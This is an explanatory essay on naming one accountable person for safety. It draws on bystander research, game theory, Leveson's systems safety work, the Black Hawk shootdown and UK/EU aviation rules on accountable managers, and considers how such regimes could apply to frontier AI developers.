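# Naming one person to answer for safety: accountable managers, senior managers regimes and frontier AI

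## How responsibility gets lost among many people, and what naming one person changes

A named-accountability regime requires an organisation that does dangerous or consequential work to name one person who has authority over a given matter and answers for it. Airlines and other civil aviation organisations must have an accountable manager with the authority to finance and carry out their activities as the rules require. In British military aviation, a named officer, the duty holder, answers personally for the risk to life from the flying under their command. Since 2016, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) has required UK banks to file with the regulator a statement of what each senior manager answers for. Such a regime might also suit frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, where researchers, security staff, lawyers and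 executives may all have a say in whether a model is safe enough to release.

These rules are meant to solve the same problem. When many people share responsibility for safety, each can assume that somebody else is dealing with a hazard, and after an accident there may be nobody who can fairly take the blame. Psychologists call the weakening of each person's sense of duty "diffusion of responsibility". The proposed solution is single-point accountability, in which exactly one named person answers for a given matter. There is decent evidence for the problem, though less than its fame suggests, and under some conditions naming one person makes things worse.

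### Responsibility, accountability, authority and liability

Suppose a village hall has a fire exit that sticks in wet weather, and the committee that runs the hall asks its caretaker to check the door before every event. The check is now his responsibility, meaning a task or outcome that someone has assigned to him. He is also accountable for it, which means he has a duty to explain his conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. At the monthly meeting he must tell the committee whether he made the checks, and the committee can dismiss him if he did not.

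Now suppose the door needs a new £900 frame, but only the treasurer can spend more than £50. The caretaker cannot cancel Saturday's wedding either. He can make sure the door is checked, but he cannot keep the guests safe because he lacks authority, which is the power to decide, spend and stop work. If the door jams and a guest breaks her wrist, a court may order the charity that owns the hall to compensate her. This is legal liability, which can fall on a party that did nothing wrong.

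Using the word "responsible" for all of this causes much confusion. In *What's my role?*, a study of responsibility for safety-critical systems with AI components, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023) follow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating four senses of the word. The caretaker has role responsibility for the door, the joiner who hung it badly has causal responsibility for the accident, and the charity has legal liability. Moral responsibility concerns whether anybody deserves blame, which the other three do not settle. Safety regimes work mainly with role responsibility, because a regulator can assign a role before anything goes wrong.

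### The seizure experiment and its critics

The classic evidence for diffusion of responsibility comes from Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. They were responding to the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which 38 neighbours had supposedly watched without calling the police. Historians and psychologists have since questioned that account. Darley and Latané suspected that the number of witnesses helped explain the reported inaction. Each witness could leave the matter to the others, expect only a share of any blame, and suppose that somebody had already called.

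To test this, they put New York University students alone in small rooms, each with headphones and a microphone. The students believed they were joining a group discussion of personal problems, but every other voice was a recording. One speaker mentioned, with embarrassment, that he was prone to seizures. On his second turn he began to stammer, asked for help, choked and fell silent. Only one microphone was live at a time, so the student could not talk to the other listeners or find out what they were doing, and the experimenter had claimed not to be listening. They measured how long the student took to leave the room, with a limit of six minutes.

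| Other listeners the student believed in | Students | Reported before the victim fell silent | Average time to respond | Chance that at least one listener would have reported by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

Every student who believed she was alone eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those who believed four others were listening. The groups were small (the famous 31% is four women out of thirteen), but the effect was large. None of the personality measures, such as alienation or acceptance of social responsibility, predicted who would help. Many of the students who stayed silent had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Darley and Latané concluded that these students had never decided against helping and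 were still stuck between two unpleasant options when the time ran out.

The last column of the table gets much less attention. It comes from a formula in the original paper, which says that if each of n listeners reports with probability P, at least one does so with probability 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. On the figures for the end of the seizure, the victim's chance of help is about the same with one listener or five, because the larger number of listeners makes up for each being less likely to report. But help comes later in the larger group. By 45 seconds, a single bystander would have helped in about half of cases, while nobody in a group of five would have. A delay of a minute can matter a great deal for a seizure, or for a model that is leaking out of a company's servers, but it may not for a hazard that takes months to develop.

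Later research confirmed the effect on individuals and showed where it is weaker. In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) pooled 105 effect sizes from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others lowered helping by 0.35 of a standard deviation, a modest effect. It was smaller when the situation looked dangerous and when the bystanders were not strangers to one another. They attribute the effect of danger to people recognising dangerous emergencies as real faster and more clearly. In an earlier experiment led by Fischer and reported in The Psychologist, participants saw a man start to get violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who sat alone went to help her, against 6% of those who sat with another person. When he was a large brute, the figures were 44% and 40%.

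Evidence from outside the laboratory is more encouraging still. For *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues coded surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander stepped in in 90.9% of them, and on average nearly four did. Each additional bystander raised the odds of help by a factor of 1.1. The study shows that a crowd does not in itself leave victims without help. It does not refute Darley and Latané, because it did not compare how an individual behaves alone and in company, and the footage comes from inner-city districts with many bars.

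The older experiment, with the student wearing headphones, is probably the better guide to how organisations behave. Most industrial hazards begin as something dull, such as an odd test result, an overdue inspection or a warning in an appendix, and a person in one department often cannot see whether another department has taken the matter up. That is closer to the student's situation than to a brawl outside a bar. However, the experiment used strangers and lasted six minutes, whereas colleagues know one another and can talk, which should help.

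### The problem of many hands

Bystander research concerns what people fail to do before something goes wrong. Afterwards, an investigator can also struggle to say whose fault it was. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. Because many officials contribute in many ways to what a government does, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result.

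An invented case shows how responsibility gets lost. A firm sells an electric heater that catches fire. The designer chose a thermostat within the tolerance the standard allows. The purchasing department switched to a cheaper supplier whose part met the same standard. The tester ran the usual tests, none of which tried a worn part in a hot room. The manager approved the heater because all three had reported no problems. Any one of the four could have prevented the fire by acting differently, but each acted sensibly given what they knew.

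*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) sets out the usual view that a person is morally responsible for an outcome if their act or omission helped to cause it and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. All four employees helped to cause the fire, but all four can plead ignorance. It then seems that either nobody is to blame or the firm as a whole is, in which case its careful employees share the blame equally with its careless ones.

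Thompson thinks people give up too early at this point, and he goes through the excuses they offer. Ignorance doesn't excuse someone who chose not to know or neglected to find out. An executive can be responsible for a mistake he didn't foresee if he foresaw that mistakes of that kind were likely, so the heater firm's manager may bear some responsibility if he knew that each report covered a single component. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" fails because everyone involved could say the same. "I had no choice" usually means the choices were unpleasant. He also regrets that the commission on the attacks of September 2001 chose not to judge individuals, since an account without such judgments is a poor guide for later officials.

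Even so, he concedes that after an investigator has assigned all the blame that individuals deserve, the harm may still be far greater than the total. He proposes appointing people in advance to watch how the organisation is built and to change it or press for changes, rather than looking for someone to blame for the whole disaster. If they neglect that job, "we will know whom to blame", even where many hands produced the disaster itself. Their fault is limited to failing to oversee the organisation, which can be proved without claiming that one person caused a disaster such as an oil spill.

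This is the best philosophical case for naming people, but Thompson admits two problems with it. Appointing overseers adds more people among whom responsibility can get lost. Overseers also need to be both independent and well informed, while the best information tends to come from friendships inside the organisation they oversee. Another danger is naming somebody who could not have prevented the harm. That person would be a "liability sink", a term Ryan and colleagues use for a human operator who absorbs the blame for what an AI system did, without having built the system or being in a position to understand it.

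### The volunteer's dilemma

Game theory provides a way to examine how much naming one person helps. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models the bystander's position as a game and explicitly links it to Darley and Latané. Each of n people gains b if at least one of them acts, and nothing otherwise. Anyone who acts loses c, which is less than b. Each person would therefore rather act than have nobody act, but would prefer that somebody else did it.

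If the players can talk, they can agree on one volunteer. If they cannot, and nothing distinguishes one from another, the natural solution is the symmetric equilibrium, in which each person acts with the same probability and nobody could do better by changing it. Call the probability that a given person does not act q. A person who acts gets b − c for certain. A person who holds back gets b unless all n − 1 others hold back too, which happens with probability qⁿ⁻¹, so the expected gain is b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹). In equilibrium the two must be equal:

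b − c = b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹), hence q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

Nobody at all acts with probability qⁿ, which is (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If acting costs a tenth of what each person gains from it, the results are these:

| People who could act | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2% | 9.8% |

As the group grows, the failure rate rises towards c/b, here 10%, but never reaches it. Adding people makes the group less reliable because each newcomer makes the others less likely to act, which outweighs the chance that the newcomer will act.

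The evidence is stronger for some columns than for others. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, tested the game on 252 students in Zurich. One player could steal 50 units from each of two or five others, and any victim could recover everybody's money by paying 25. Individual victims paid less often in the larger groups, as the theory predicts. There is weaker evidence that collective failure rises with group size. It did not rise in the seizure experiment, where two listeners were as likely as one to produce help, and the street footage suggests that it falls.

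If one member of the group is named and the others take this as permission to stop checking, the chance that a hazard goes unattended is the chance that the named person fails. With the numbers above, naming someone improves on a group of ten only if that person fails less than 7.7% of the time. The threshold is 5.6% for a group of five and 1% for a pair. A conscientious manager who misses one hazard in twenty would be better than ten colleagues who each hope that another will deal with it, hardly better than five, and five times worse than two. If the others keep checking and catch half of what the manager misses, failures fall from 5% to 2.5%. So it matters a good deal whether the staff think the appointment relieves them of checking.

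This assumes that the named person wants to act. In the game she does, because c is less than b. But in a company, the cost of halting work can fall on one manager, in pay and standing, while the benefit is spread over everyone. Suppose everyone else relies on her, and she expects a penalty worth s if she lets the hazard pass. She gets b − c if she acts and −s if she does not, so she acts when c is less than b + s. If c is 30 and b is 10, the expected penalty must exceed 20. If she thinks she has a one-in-ten chance of being fined 100, the expected penalty is only 10, so she will not act.

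The other way is to make acting easier. Przepiorka and Diekmann ran a second version in which one victim paid 25 to intervene and the rest paid 35. Without any discussion, the groups came to rely on the player who paid less, and after some rounds that player intervened as often in large groups as in small ones. They also cite a field experiment in which people heard someone fall from a ladder. Trained nurses who were with other people helped as readily as subjects who were alone, but students who were with other people did not. Whatever her job title, a manager is in the nurses' position if she can stop work with one telephone call, but not if she must first persuade three committees.

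### What having to answer does to judgement

A person who has to answer for a matter may act more readily but still judge it badly. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on this question in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder and more self-critically. It works best when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience that is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask and has not revealed its own views. If people know the audience's views, they tend to shift towards them. If they have already committed themselves, they spend their effort on defending what they did.

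The review also distinguishes accountability for process, where the audience judges how someone reached a decision, from accountability for outcome, where it judges only the result. People held accountable for process were more likely to weigh the evidence even-handedly. Outcome accountability could make people persist with a failing course, because abandoning it would mean admitting a mistake. Most of this evidence comes from laboratory tasks that lasted minutes or hours, and people may behave differently over a career. But when disasters are rare, there is also a statistical reason to look at process. A manager who runs a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe every year has a 90% chance of going a decade without one, and her results would then hide the risk she had taken.

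Judging managers by their process can also fail. A manager who knows that a regulator will examine her records has reason to produce good records, but good records don't always reflect good decisions. To tell the difference, an overseer needs to know the work about as well as the manager does, which is again the independence problem that Thompson describes.

### Four things a regime can do

Lawmakers who want one person to answer for safety can name that person, give them authority, supply them with information, and impose sanctions for failure. Naming is the easiest of these measures and does the least. It settles who should act when anyone could, and the named person can no longer claim to have left the matter to a colleague. Authority makes it easier to act, and a named person without it is like the caretaker responsible for a door he cannot repair. Information prevents the named person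 from pleading ignorance, but in a large organisation it has to pass upwards through people who may have reasons to soften it. Sanctions matter most where the named person would lose more than they gained by stopping work.

Sanctions can discourage people from reporting safety problems or looking for them. Ryan and colleagues hold that good safety practice depends on a just culture, in which staff can report mistakes without fear of blame. A just culture in the full sense still allows punishment for gross negligence, and a regime can reserve its penalties for the senior person while protecting the staff who report to her. But she decides how welcome bad news is, and a penalty based on what she knew gives her a motive to know less. The penalty therefore has to cover what she should have found out.

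## Leveson on assigning responsibility for safety

In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone knows that there is a hazard and that somebody has to act. Before many real accidents, however, people wrongly believed that a colleague had already acted. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studies how such beliefs arise. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that organisations must assign safety duties explicitly and that looking for someone to blame makes accidents more likely. A law that names individuals and then punishes them follows her advice on assigning duties but appears to ignore her warning about blame.

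### Accidents as failures of control

In her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank must stay below a limit. An operator reads a gauge and opens a valve when the pressure climbs. A supervisor sets the operator's procedures and checks the logs, and a regulator similarly sets rules for the company and checks that it follows them. These layers of people, organisations and machines form the safety control structure. An accident occurs when this structure fails to keep the system within its limits, which can happen even if every component works as designed.

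Any controller, human or machine, needs a goal, the authority and means to act on it, a model of the process, and feedback to keep that model accurate. For an operator managing the pressure in a tank, the goal is to keep the pressure below a limit, the means is a valve, the model is an idea of what is going on inside the tank and how it will respond, and the feedback comes from a gauge. If the gauge sticks at a normal reading while the pressure rises, even a conscientious operator with full authority will let the tank burst. Appointing someone to answer for safety gives that person a goal and perhaps some authority, but the rest of the organisation has to supply the model and the feedback.

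### Where two jobs meet

When several people control parts of an operation, each also needs to know what the others are doing. Leveson draws on the French psychologist Jacques Leplat's observation that accidents are most likely in overlap areas, where two controllers act on the same process, and in boundary areas, where they control separate processes that adjoin.

The crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore shows the danger of overlapping responsibilities. During the approach, one pilot switched off his flight director, an instrument that guides the crew, and assumed the other pilot would do the same. The other pilot left his on, so the automatic systems did not control the airspeed properly, and the aircraft came down short of the runway.

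Leplat gives the example of an iron and steel plant where accidents were frequent at the boundary between the blast furnace and transport departments. A signal that was supposed to tell transport workers the state of the furnace broke, and it stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to repair it. Another study that Leplat cites found that 67% of the steel industry's technical incidents with material damage happened in areas of shared activity, though these were only a small part of all work areas. One explanation, from Faverge, a colleague in Leplat's field, is that communication gets harder when there are more management levels between the workers and their nearest common manager.

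The loss of a Milstar military satellite followed the same pattern. The satellite's Titan/Centaur launch vehicle flew with wrong figures that engineers had loaded into its control software from a tape. Investigators later found that nobody had tested the software with the actual tape. Each testing and assurance group had assumed that another group was doing so, and the manager they shared was far above them.

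The departments at the steel plant resemble the bystanders in the seizure experiment, since both departments knew that something was wrong and each left it to the other. The Milstar groups, by contrast, believed the test was being taken care of, so making it easier for them to volunteer would not have helped. One group needed to be responsible for the test, and every other group needed to know which group that was.

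Another round of checking might not have caught the error either, because a new group could have made the same assumption. Engineers have had a similar problem with backup equipment. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* describes an experimental NASA aircraft with two versions of its control software, so that one could protect against errors in the other. Every software problem in its flight tests came from the extra code that managed the two versions, not from the simpler control software.

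### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, in clear weather over northern Iraq, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters and killed all 26 people aboard. The fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel, which the United States and its allies had set up to protect Kurdish refugees. Their pilots mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones after visual passes lasting a few seconds, and fired without consulting the officer who was supposed to control such engagements. These were bad mistakes, but the pilots should have had help. An AWACS, a radar aircraft that works as an airborne control tower, was watching the zone with a mission crew of about nineteen, but nobody on board told the pilots that the helicopters were friendly.

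Leveson uses the official reports and two books, one by the mother of a victim, to reconstruct what each person believed. The AWACS had an en route controller for aircraft flying to and from the zone and a zone controller for aircraft inside it. Formal procedure required the en route controller to hand each aircraft over at the border. In practice, crews did not do this for helicopters, which usually went only as far as Zakhu, a village just inside Iraq.

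That morning the helicopters landed at Zakhu and then set off for Irbil, deep in the zone. Their pilots radioed that they were flying from "Whiskey" to "Lima", the code names for the two places, and believed the AWACS was tracking them. The en route controller did not know where Lima was and did not look it up. He thought the helicopters were still close to the border. The zone controller had never spoken to them, because they had stayed on the en route frequency.

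The air surveillance officer believed she had to track aircraft only south of the 36th parallel. Her colleagues believed she covered unidentified aircraft everywhere, and under Air Force regulations they were right. When mountains hid the helicopters from the radar, she placed a flashing arrow at their last known position on the screen of the senior director, who supervised the controllers. He did not respond, and the arrow disappeared after sixty seconds. A few minutes later, the lead fighter pilot reported an unknown contact and was told that the AWACS had nothing on its radar at that spot. When he called again, the answer was "hits there", which meant only that the radar had picked something up. The mission crew commander later testified that nobody had the specific job of monitoring helicopters in the zone.

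All of this had causes higher up the chain of command. An Army coordination centre ran the helicopters, while a separate air component ran the Air Force's aircraft and had tactical control over everything that flew in the zone. Their only common commander was the general in charge of the whole task force. He was four steps above the fighter pilots, whose chain of command ran through an officer aboard the AWACS, a mission director on the ground and the head of the air component. When the mission changed in 1991, the task force lost the post that linked the Army and Air Force sides, and nobody took over its duties. The general approved the flight to Irbil in writing the day before, and his staff told the Army, but the details never reached the air component.

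If the law had required one name, the general would have been the obvious choice. He had ultimate responsibility for coordinating the helicopters with other aircraft, and he had the authority to change the procedures. He had flown on the helicopters dozens of times as a passenger and came to believe that the AWACS followed them. He also flew F-16 fighters, and because he saw the helicopters' times at F-16 briefings, he assumed that every squadron received them. In fact, F-16 staff had asked for the times, while the F-15 squadron across the street had not. So the general had a goal and authority, but his model of the operation was wrong and the feedback he received kept confirming it.

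A simple table of duties could have exposed the gap, provided that someone compared the duties on paper with what people thought they were doing:

| Duty | Holder on paper | What people believed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track friendly helicopters inside the zone | Zone controller, after a handover | The en route controller thought they would stay near the border; the crew commander thought nobody had the job | No handover took place |
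| Identify unknown aircraft in the zone | Air surveillance officer | She thought her area stopped at the 36th parallel; the others thought it did not | Two answers for the same airspace |
| Tell fighter pilots where helicopters are going | AWACS crew, using radio reports from the helicopters | The general thought the crew was following the flights | The crew did not use the place codes |
| Match Army and Air Force flight plans | The general, with no working link beneath him | Most senior staff thought it was not their job | Nobody did it day to day |
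| Approve an attack on an unidentified aircraft | Officer aboard the AWACS | He expected the pilots to ask; some pilots thought they could decide if a threat was imminent | Two views of who could decide |

Such a table is easier to write after an accident than before one, because the first row appears only if somebody thinks to list helicopters separately from other aircraft. But the helicopters had often flown beyond Zakhu in the previous three years, so an ordinary review could have identified the need for that row. After the shootdown, the military explicitly required AWACS controllers to watch the whole zone on radar and regularly broadcast the positions of friendly helicopters to everyone flying there.

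### Looking for gaps before an accident

The software engineer Ian Sommerville, in *Models for Responsibility Assignment*, offers a more systematic way to draw up such tables. His models keep consequential responsibility, his term for something close to accountability, apart from the work itself. For each goal, the modeller records who answers for it, who carries out the tasks, who takes over when something unusual happens, and what evidence would show that the work was done. The modeller then looks for six kinds of flaw:

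| Flaw | Meaning | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Unassigned | Nobody has the duty, often because the designers thought only about normal operation | Look for a holder in normal conditions and in emergencies |
| Duplicated | Several people believe they hold the duty and may carry it out differently | Compare the details of neighbouring duties |
| Uncommunicated | The holder does not know about it | Go through the model with the people in it |
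| Misassigned | The holder lacks the competence or resources | Ask the holder, and examine what the duty involves |
| Overloaded | The holder has too many duties to carry out properly | Add up everything that one person has to do |
| Fragile | Nobody can take over if the holder is away | Look for critical duties with a single holder |

Several of these flaws were present on the AWACS. If the surveillance officer's testimony was accurate, no one had told her about her duty. The zone controller's duty may have been assigned to the wrong person, since he had qualified only two months earlier and had never done the job on an operation. Official guidance at the time recommended putting the least experienced controller in that position.

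Sommerville tried the method on a hospital's system for allocating beds. A bed manager answered for finding each incoming patient a bed, and an admissions secretary allocated the beds using a database. Ward nurses were supposed to update the database whenever a patient left. Every task was formally assigned to someone, but the database was rarely accurate because nurses put patients before data entry. They also sometimes kept an empty bed off the system so that the hospital could not cancel the operation of someone they knew was due to arrive. The administrator with authority over bed allocation could not order them to stop, because they reported to a different director.

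The hospital still coped. When the database showed no free beds, the bed manager rang the wards or walked round them, then negotiated with the nurses over any bed she found. She had once been a nurse and knew why the figures were wrong. She had no authority over the people she depended on, but she knew how they worked and could get good feedback, which often matters more than a tidy chart. A regulator who had read only the chart would have missed both the problem and how the bed manager solved it.

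Sommerville acknowledges that his models have limits. People find it hard to describe their own responsibilities and forget some of them. The best method he knows for identifying them is to observe people at work for a long time, which is impractical for most organisations. Models also go out of date, as the task force's operations plan had by 1994. Some organisations would rather not write down who answers for what, because vagueness lets everyone shift responsibility to someone else.

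A system of single-point accountability would be fragile if each duty had exactly one holder. Sommerville would give every critical duty more than one. This is compatible with single-point accountability if several people share the tasks, including a deputy who can stop work when the manager is on a plane, and only one person is accountable for them. Sommerville describes ordinary delegation this way, with a university admissions officer who can pass routine applications to a secretary and still answer for the decisions.

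### Neither everyone's job nor a separate department's

Companies often say that safety is everyone's responsibility, which Leveson calls a well-meaning misunderstanding. Her evidence is the American intercontinental missile programme of the 1950s, whose managers cared so much about safety that they made it everybody's responsibility and gave nobody the specific task of looking after it. Many incidents followed, particularly at the interfaces between subsystems, and the managers learned that somebody had to lead. Engineers spend nearly all their time on what a system is supposed to do, so Leveson thinks someone must be responsible for thinking about what it must not do.

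Creating a safety department may not solve the problem. If its staff are isolated from important decisions and have no power over the people who run the operation, they can do little more than comment on choices others have already made. Leveson thinks the worst place to put safety is in quality assurance, where it becomes an inspection at the end of the process and staff often lack the prestige to win an argument. NASA did this before it lost the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, and she believes the arrangement helped weaken the agency's safety culture. Its safety staff were not fully independent and had too little influence to prevent the loss.

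The board that investigated the *Columbia* accident observed, in a passage Leveson quotes, that organisations which succeed with dangerous technology let their technical and safety engineers set the technical requirements and decide when to waive them. Those engineers have a voice "equal to yet independent of" that of programme managers, who have to worry about cost and schedule. The board wanted engineers to have authority as well as independence, which would let them refuse a waiver instead of only advising against it.

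Leveson proposes assigning safety duties at every level and connecting them. The US Navy did this when it developed Aegis, a large shipboard combat system. The Navy's principal for safety chaired a working group that included the main contractor's safety lead and representatives of various Navy offices. Each member coordinated safety work in their own organisation and reported unresolved problems to the group. Similar groups worked at lower levels, and the top group supplied information to a separate Navy board that reviewed weapon safety. The aim was to keep the overseers close enough to understand the project without becoming part of it.

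Leveson also gives a long checklist of duties, drawn from her experience and from accident reports. Managers should, for example, create the safety control structure and watch for unplanned changes in it, set up a procedure for resolving conflicts between safety and schedule, and make sure somebody carries out the recommendations of each accident investigation. Every duty on the list needs authority, accountability, feedback and communication channels.

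In 2006, an aircraft took off from the wrong runway at Lexington airport in Kentucky after managers had broken this rule. They had told the local air traffic control managers to cut the control tower's budget and also to staff the tower separately from the radar. It was impossible to do both, so the local managers cut the budget and did not add the extra staff. The managers above them did not know, because they received no effective feedback. In the week before the accident, temporary changes to the taxi routes had confused other crews, and the right people did not hear about that either.

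Leveson writes that the duties on her list will probably have to be divided across the structure rather than each given to one person, with one group doing the work and others above it supervising. She insists that someone must have the job of making sure the divided duties are carried out. This leaves room for a single senior person who answers for the whole arrangement, but it doesn't support the idea that such a person can replace the rest of it.

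### The case against blame

"Blame is the enemy of safety" is one of the assumptions on which Leveson builds STAMP. One of her reasons, given in her earlier paper, is that the causes of an accident can always be traced further back, but an investigator who wants a culprit tends to stop after finding one. In 1995 an American Airlines pilot approaching Cali, in Colombia, entered "R" into the flight computer when he needed to type "ROZO". The computer selected a beacon near Bogotá and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Pilot error would explain the turn, but an inquiry that stopped there would leave the approach chart unchanged, and the chart identified the Rozo beacon as R. The turn could also be explained by the computer, which did not warn him that he had picked a distant beacon, by the airline's training, or by the lack of an international standard for navigation databases.

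Her other reason is that fear cuts off feedback. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, one worker wrote in a confidential survey that he was terrified of dropping things from a height because he might be sacked. The area below was fenced off, so he was not worried about hurting anyone. Investigators found that many workers entered false data in the rig's safety reporting system, which gave the company a distorted view of the risks. The threat of punishment can also distract people. In 2005, a Japanese commuter train crashed, killing the driver and 106 passengers. By Leveson's account, the driver failed to slow down for a curve because he was on the phone, trying to avoid being reported for a minor infraction.

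These cases are persuasive evidence that punishment can do harm, and aviation regulators took the point seriously enough to protect pilots who report their own mistakes. But a collection of accidents is weak evidence of how often punishment does harm, because it leaves out the accidents that fear of punishment prevented.

Leveson argues that a just culture makes more people accountable, in reply to the complaint that it lets people off. An ordinary inquiry holds the controller or the train driver to account, while a just culture also holds to account the managers who put that person under pressure and the engineers who designed a confusing screen. Following the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, she suggests that being accountable should mean taking responsibility for solving the design problem behind the mistake. She thinks the exception for gross negligence applies to senior managers as much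 as to operators.

### Combining named duties with personal penalties

Leveson's position is therefore closer to a named-accountability regime than her slogan suggests, because she accepts explicit duties and some punishment. Whether the two can work together depends largely on what people are punished for.

The official investigation of the Black Hawk shootdown identified 130 factors. Punishing someone for the deaths themselves would mean picking a culprit from among the people behind those factors. The military court-martialled only the AWACS senior director, and the court acquitted him. Punishing someone for neglecting the control structure would have meant asking whose job it was to make sure that someone took over the duties of the lost liaison post, which is a much narrower question. Thompson's overseers would answer for the same sort of failure.

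In 1994 nobody could have answered that question. A hearing officer considered whether to blame the task force's chief of staff for the breakdown in communication and recommended no action, partly because the chief of staff had neither instructions nor a particular reason to ask how information passed between the staff and the air component. That was a fair defence. A written duty would have removed it, and the chief of staff would also have known what to check while there was still time. Personal penalties are fairer when responsibility is explicitly assigned, because otherwise they tend to fall on whoever was closest to the accident.

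Even if a regulator wrote the duties carefully, some of the damage would remain. After the shootdown, the second fighter pilot told investigators that he had not identified the helicopters as either friendly or hostile. Six months later, at a hearing on whether he should face 26 charges of negligent homicide, he testified that he could identify them as the Iraqi type. Leveson repeatedly gives up on establishing what people knew or believed, because they were speaking under threat of prison. Lawmakers who want personal penalties therefore need to separate the inquiry into causes from the one that decides on punishment, or they will lose much of what they could have learned from the accident.

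Penalties also give managers a reason to negotiate narrower duties. A manager who can lose her career over anything in her job description will want less in it. If all managers do this, each will leave out the difficult work shared with the next department, and the law will have created more boundary areas like the one where the steel plant's signal stayed broken. A regulator can limit this by checking the job descriptions against one another before approving them, and by making one senior person answer for any duty they leave out.

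## The accountable manager in civil aviation

In civil aviation, a senior person already answers for duties that other managers might leave out of their job descriptions. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK's aviation regulator, applies rules that the country kept from European Union law. Under the CAA's *ORO.GEN.210 Personnel requirements*, every airline must appoint an accountable manager with the authority to ensure that "all activities can be financed and carried out" as the rules require. The manager must also establish and maintain an effective management system. *ORO.GEN.200 Management system* gives the manager "a direct safety accountability" and requires clear lines of responsibility throughout the company.

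### Control of the money

Suppose an airline's head of maintenance wants to keep an aircraft on the ground until a £200,000 part arrives, which means cancelling a weekend of flights. If he answers for safety but the finance director controls the budget, he can't approve the purchase himself. If the aircraft flies and something breaks, he can say that he asked for the part, and the finance director can say that nobody told her it was urgent. An accountable manager who knows about the problem has neither excuse, because she can buy the part and cancel the flights.

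Under the CAA's guidance for maintenance companies, *AMC1 145.A.30(a) Personnel requirements*, the accountable manager is normally the chief executive, whose position brings overall responsibility for running the company and "in particular financial" responsibility. The accountable manager need not know much about maintenance, since the company's manual sets the technical standards. If the company appoints someone else, it has to show that this person has direct access to the chief executive and enough funding for the planned work.

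Other branches of aviation require a little more knowledge. The CAA's *GM 21.A.145(c)(1) Approval requirements* calls for the accountable manager of an aircraft factory to have sufficient knowledge as well as authority. The CAA's *CAMO.A.305 Personnel requirements*, which covers the organisations that keep track of what maintenance each aircraft needs, requires a basic understanding of the regulation. Where an airline does this work itself, its accountable manager must also be the accountable manager for that work. One manager therefore answers for both flying and maintenance, whereas the furnace and transport departments at Leplat's steel plant seem to have had only a distant common manager.

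The drawback of defining the post this way is that aviation regulators have given final accountability to the kind of manager the *Columbia* board wanted engineers to be independent of. She cannot claim that somebody else refused the money, but she may still decide not to spend it. If she is not an engineer, she may not realise what she is risking unless the people below her tell her.

### The posts below the accountable manager

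The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes detailed guidance on who those people should be. *GM3 ORO.GEN.200(a)(3) Management system* and the guidance that follows it describe how airlines should check their own compliance. A similar EASA text for flight training organisations describes the safety manager and safety review board.

| Post or body | Main work | Link to the accountable manager |
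|---|---|---|
| Nominated persons | Keep the organisation in compliance with the rules | They are ultimately responsible to her |
| Compliance monitoring manager | Audits whether departments follow the rules and the company's own procedures | Has direct access to her |
| Safety manager | Helps departments identify hazards, follows up on remedies and starts internal investigations | Reports to her on safety performance |
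| Safety review board | Heads of department check that safety work is on time and has enough resources | She chairs it |

The compliance monitoring manager cannot also be one of the nominated persons, and nobody may audit work that they are responsible for. These rules provide some of the independence that Thompson wanted for his overseers. The compliance monitoring manager has access to the accountable manager but cannot overrule her. In a small, simple company, usually one with no more than 20 staff, the accountable manager may do the compliance monitoring herself if she is competent, which removes the check.

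Only some of these posts are compulsory. The regulation requires an accountable manager, but EASA's *FAQ n.19140* (2014) explains that it does not require a safety manager, and that appointing one is only one way to comply.

EASA also applies the principle of single-point accountability between companies. When several companies take part in an operation, its guidance for larger operators recommends that "only one party is responsible" for each aspect, to prevent coordination errors. An airline that hires an uncertified firm to do part of its work must bring that firm under its own approval and consider the hazards of the work in its own management system. From March 2028, under EASA's guidance, the written contract should also define authority and accountability for safety.

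### Signing the statement and changing the manager

The accountable manager signs a statement that the company will follow the regulations and its own manuals at all times. For organisations that manage airworthiness, the CAA's *AMC1 CAMO.A.300(a)(1) Continuing airworthiness management exposition (CAME)* gives model wording. The signatory acknowledges that the CAA may limit, suspend or revoke the organisation's approval if the organisation fails to meet its obligations. If an airline loses that approval, its air operator certificate also becomes invalid, and it cannot carry passengers without one. If the accountable manager is not the chief executive, the chief executive must also sign.

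The sanction in this statement falls on the company. Neither ORO.GEN.200 nor ORO.GEN.210 sets a fine or a ban for the accountable manager, though she may be liable under other laws. A threat to the certificate should still give her a strong reason to attend to safety, because a chief executive whose airline cannot fly has lost most of what the job is worth. But grounding an airline strands its passengers and puts its staff out of work, so a regulator may hesitate to do it except in an emergency, which weakens the deterrent.

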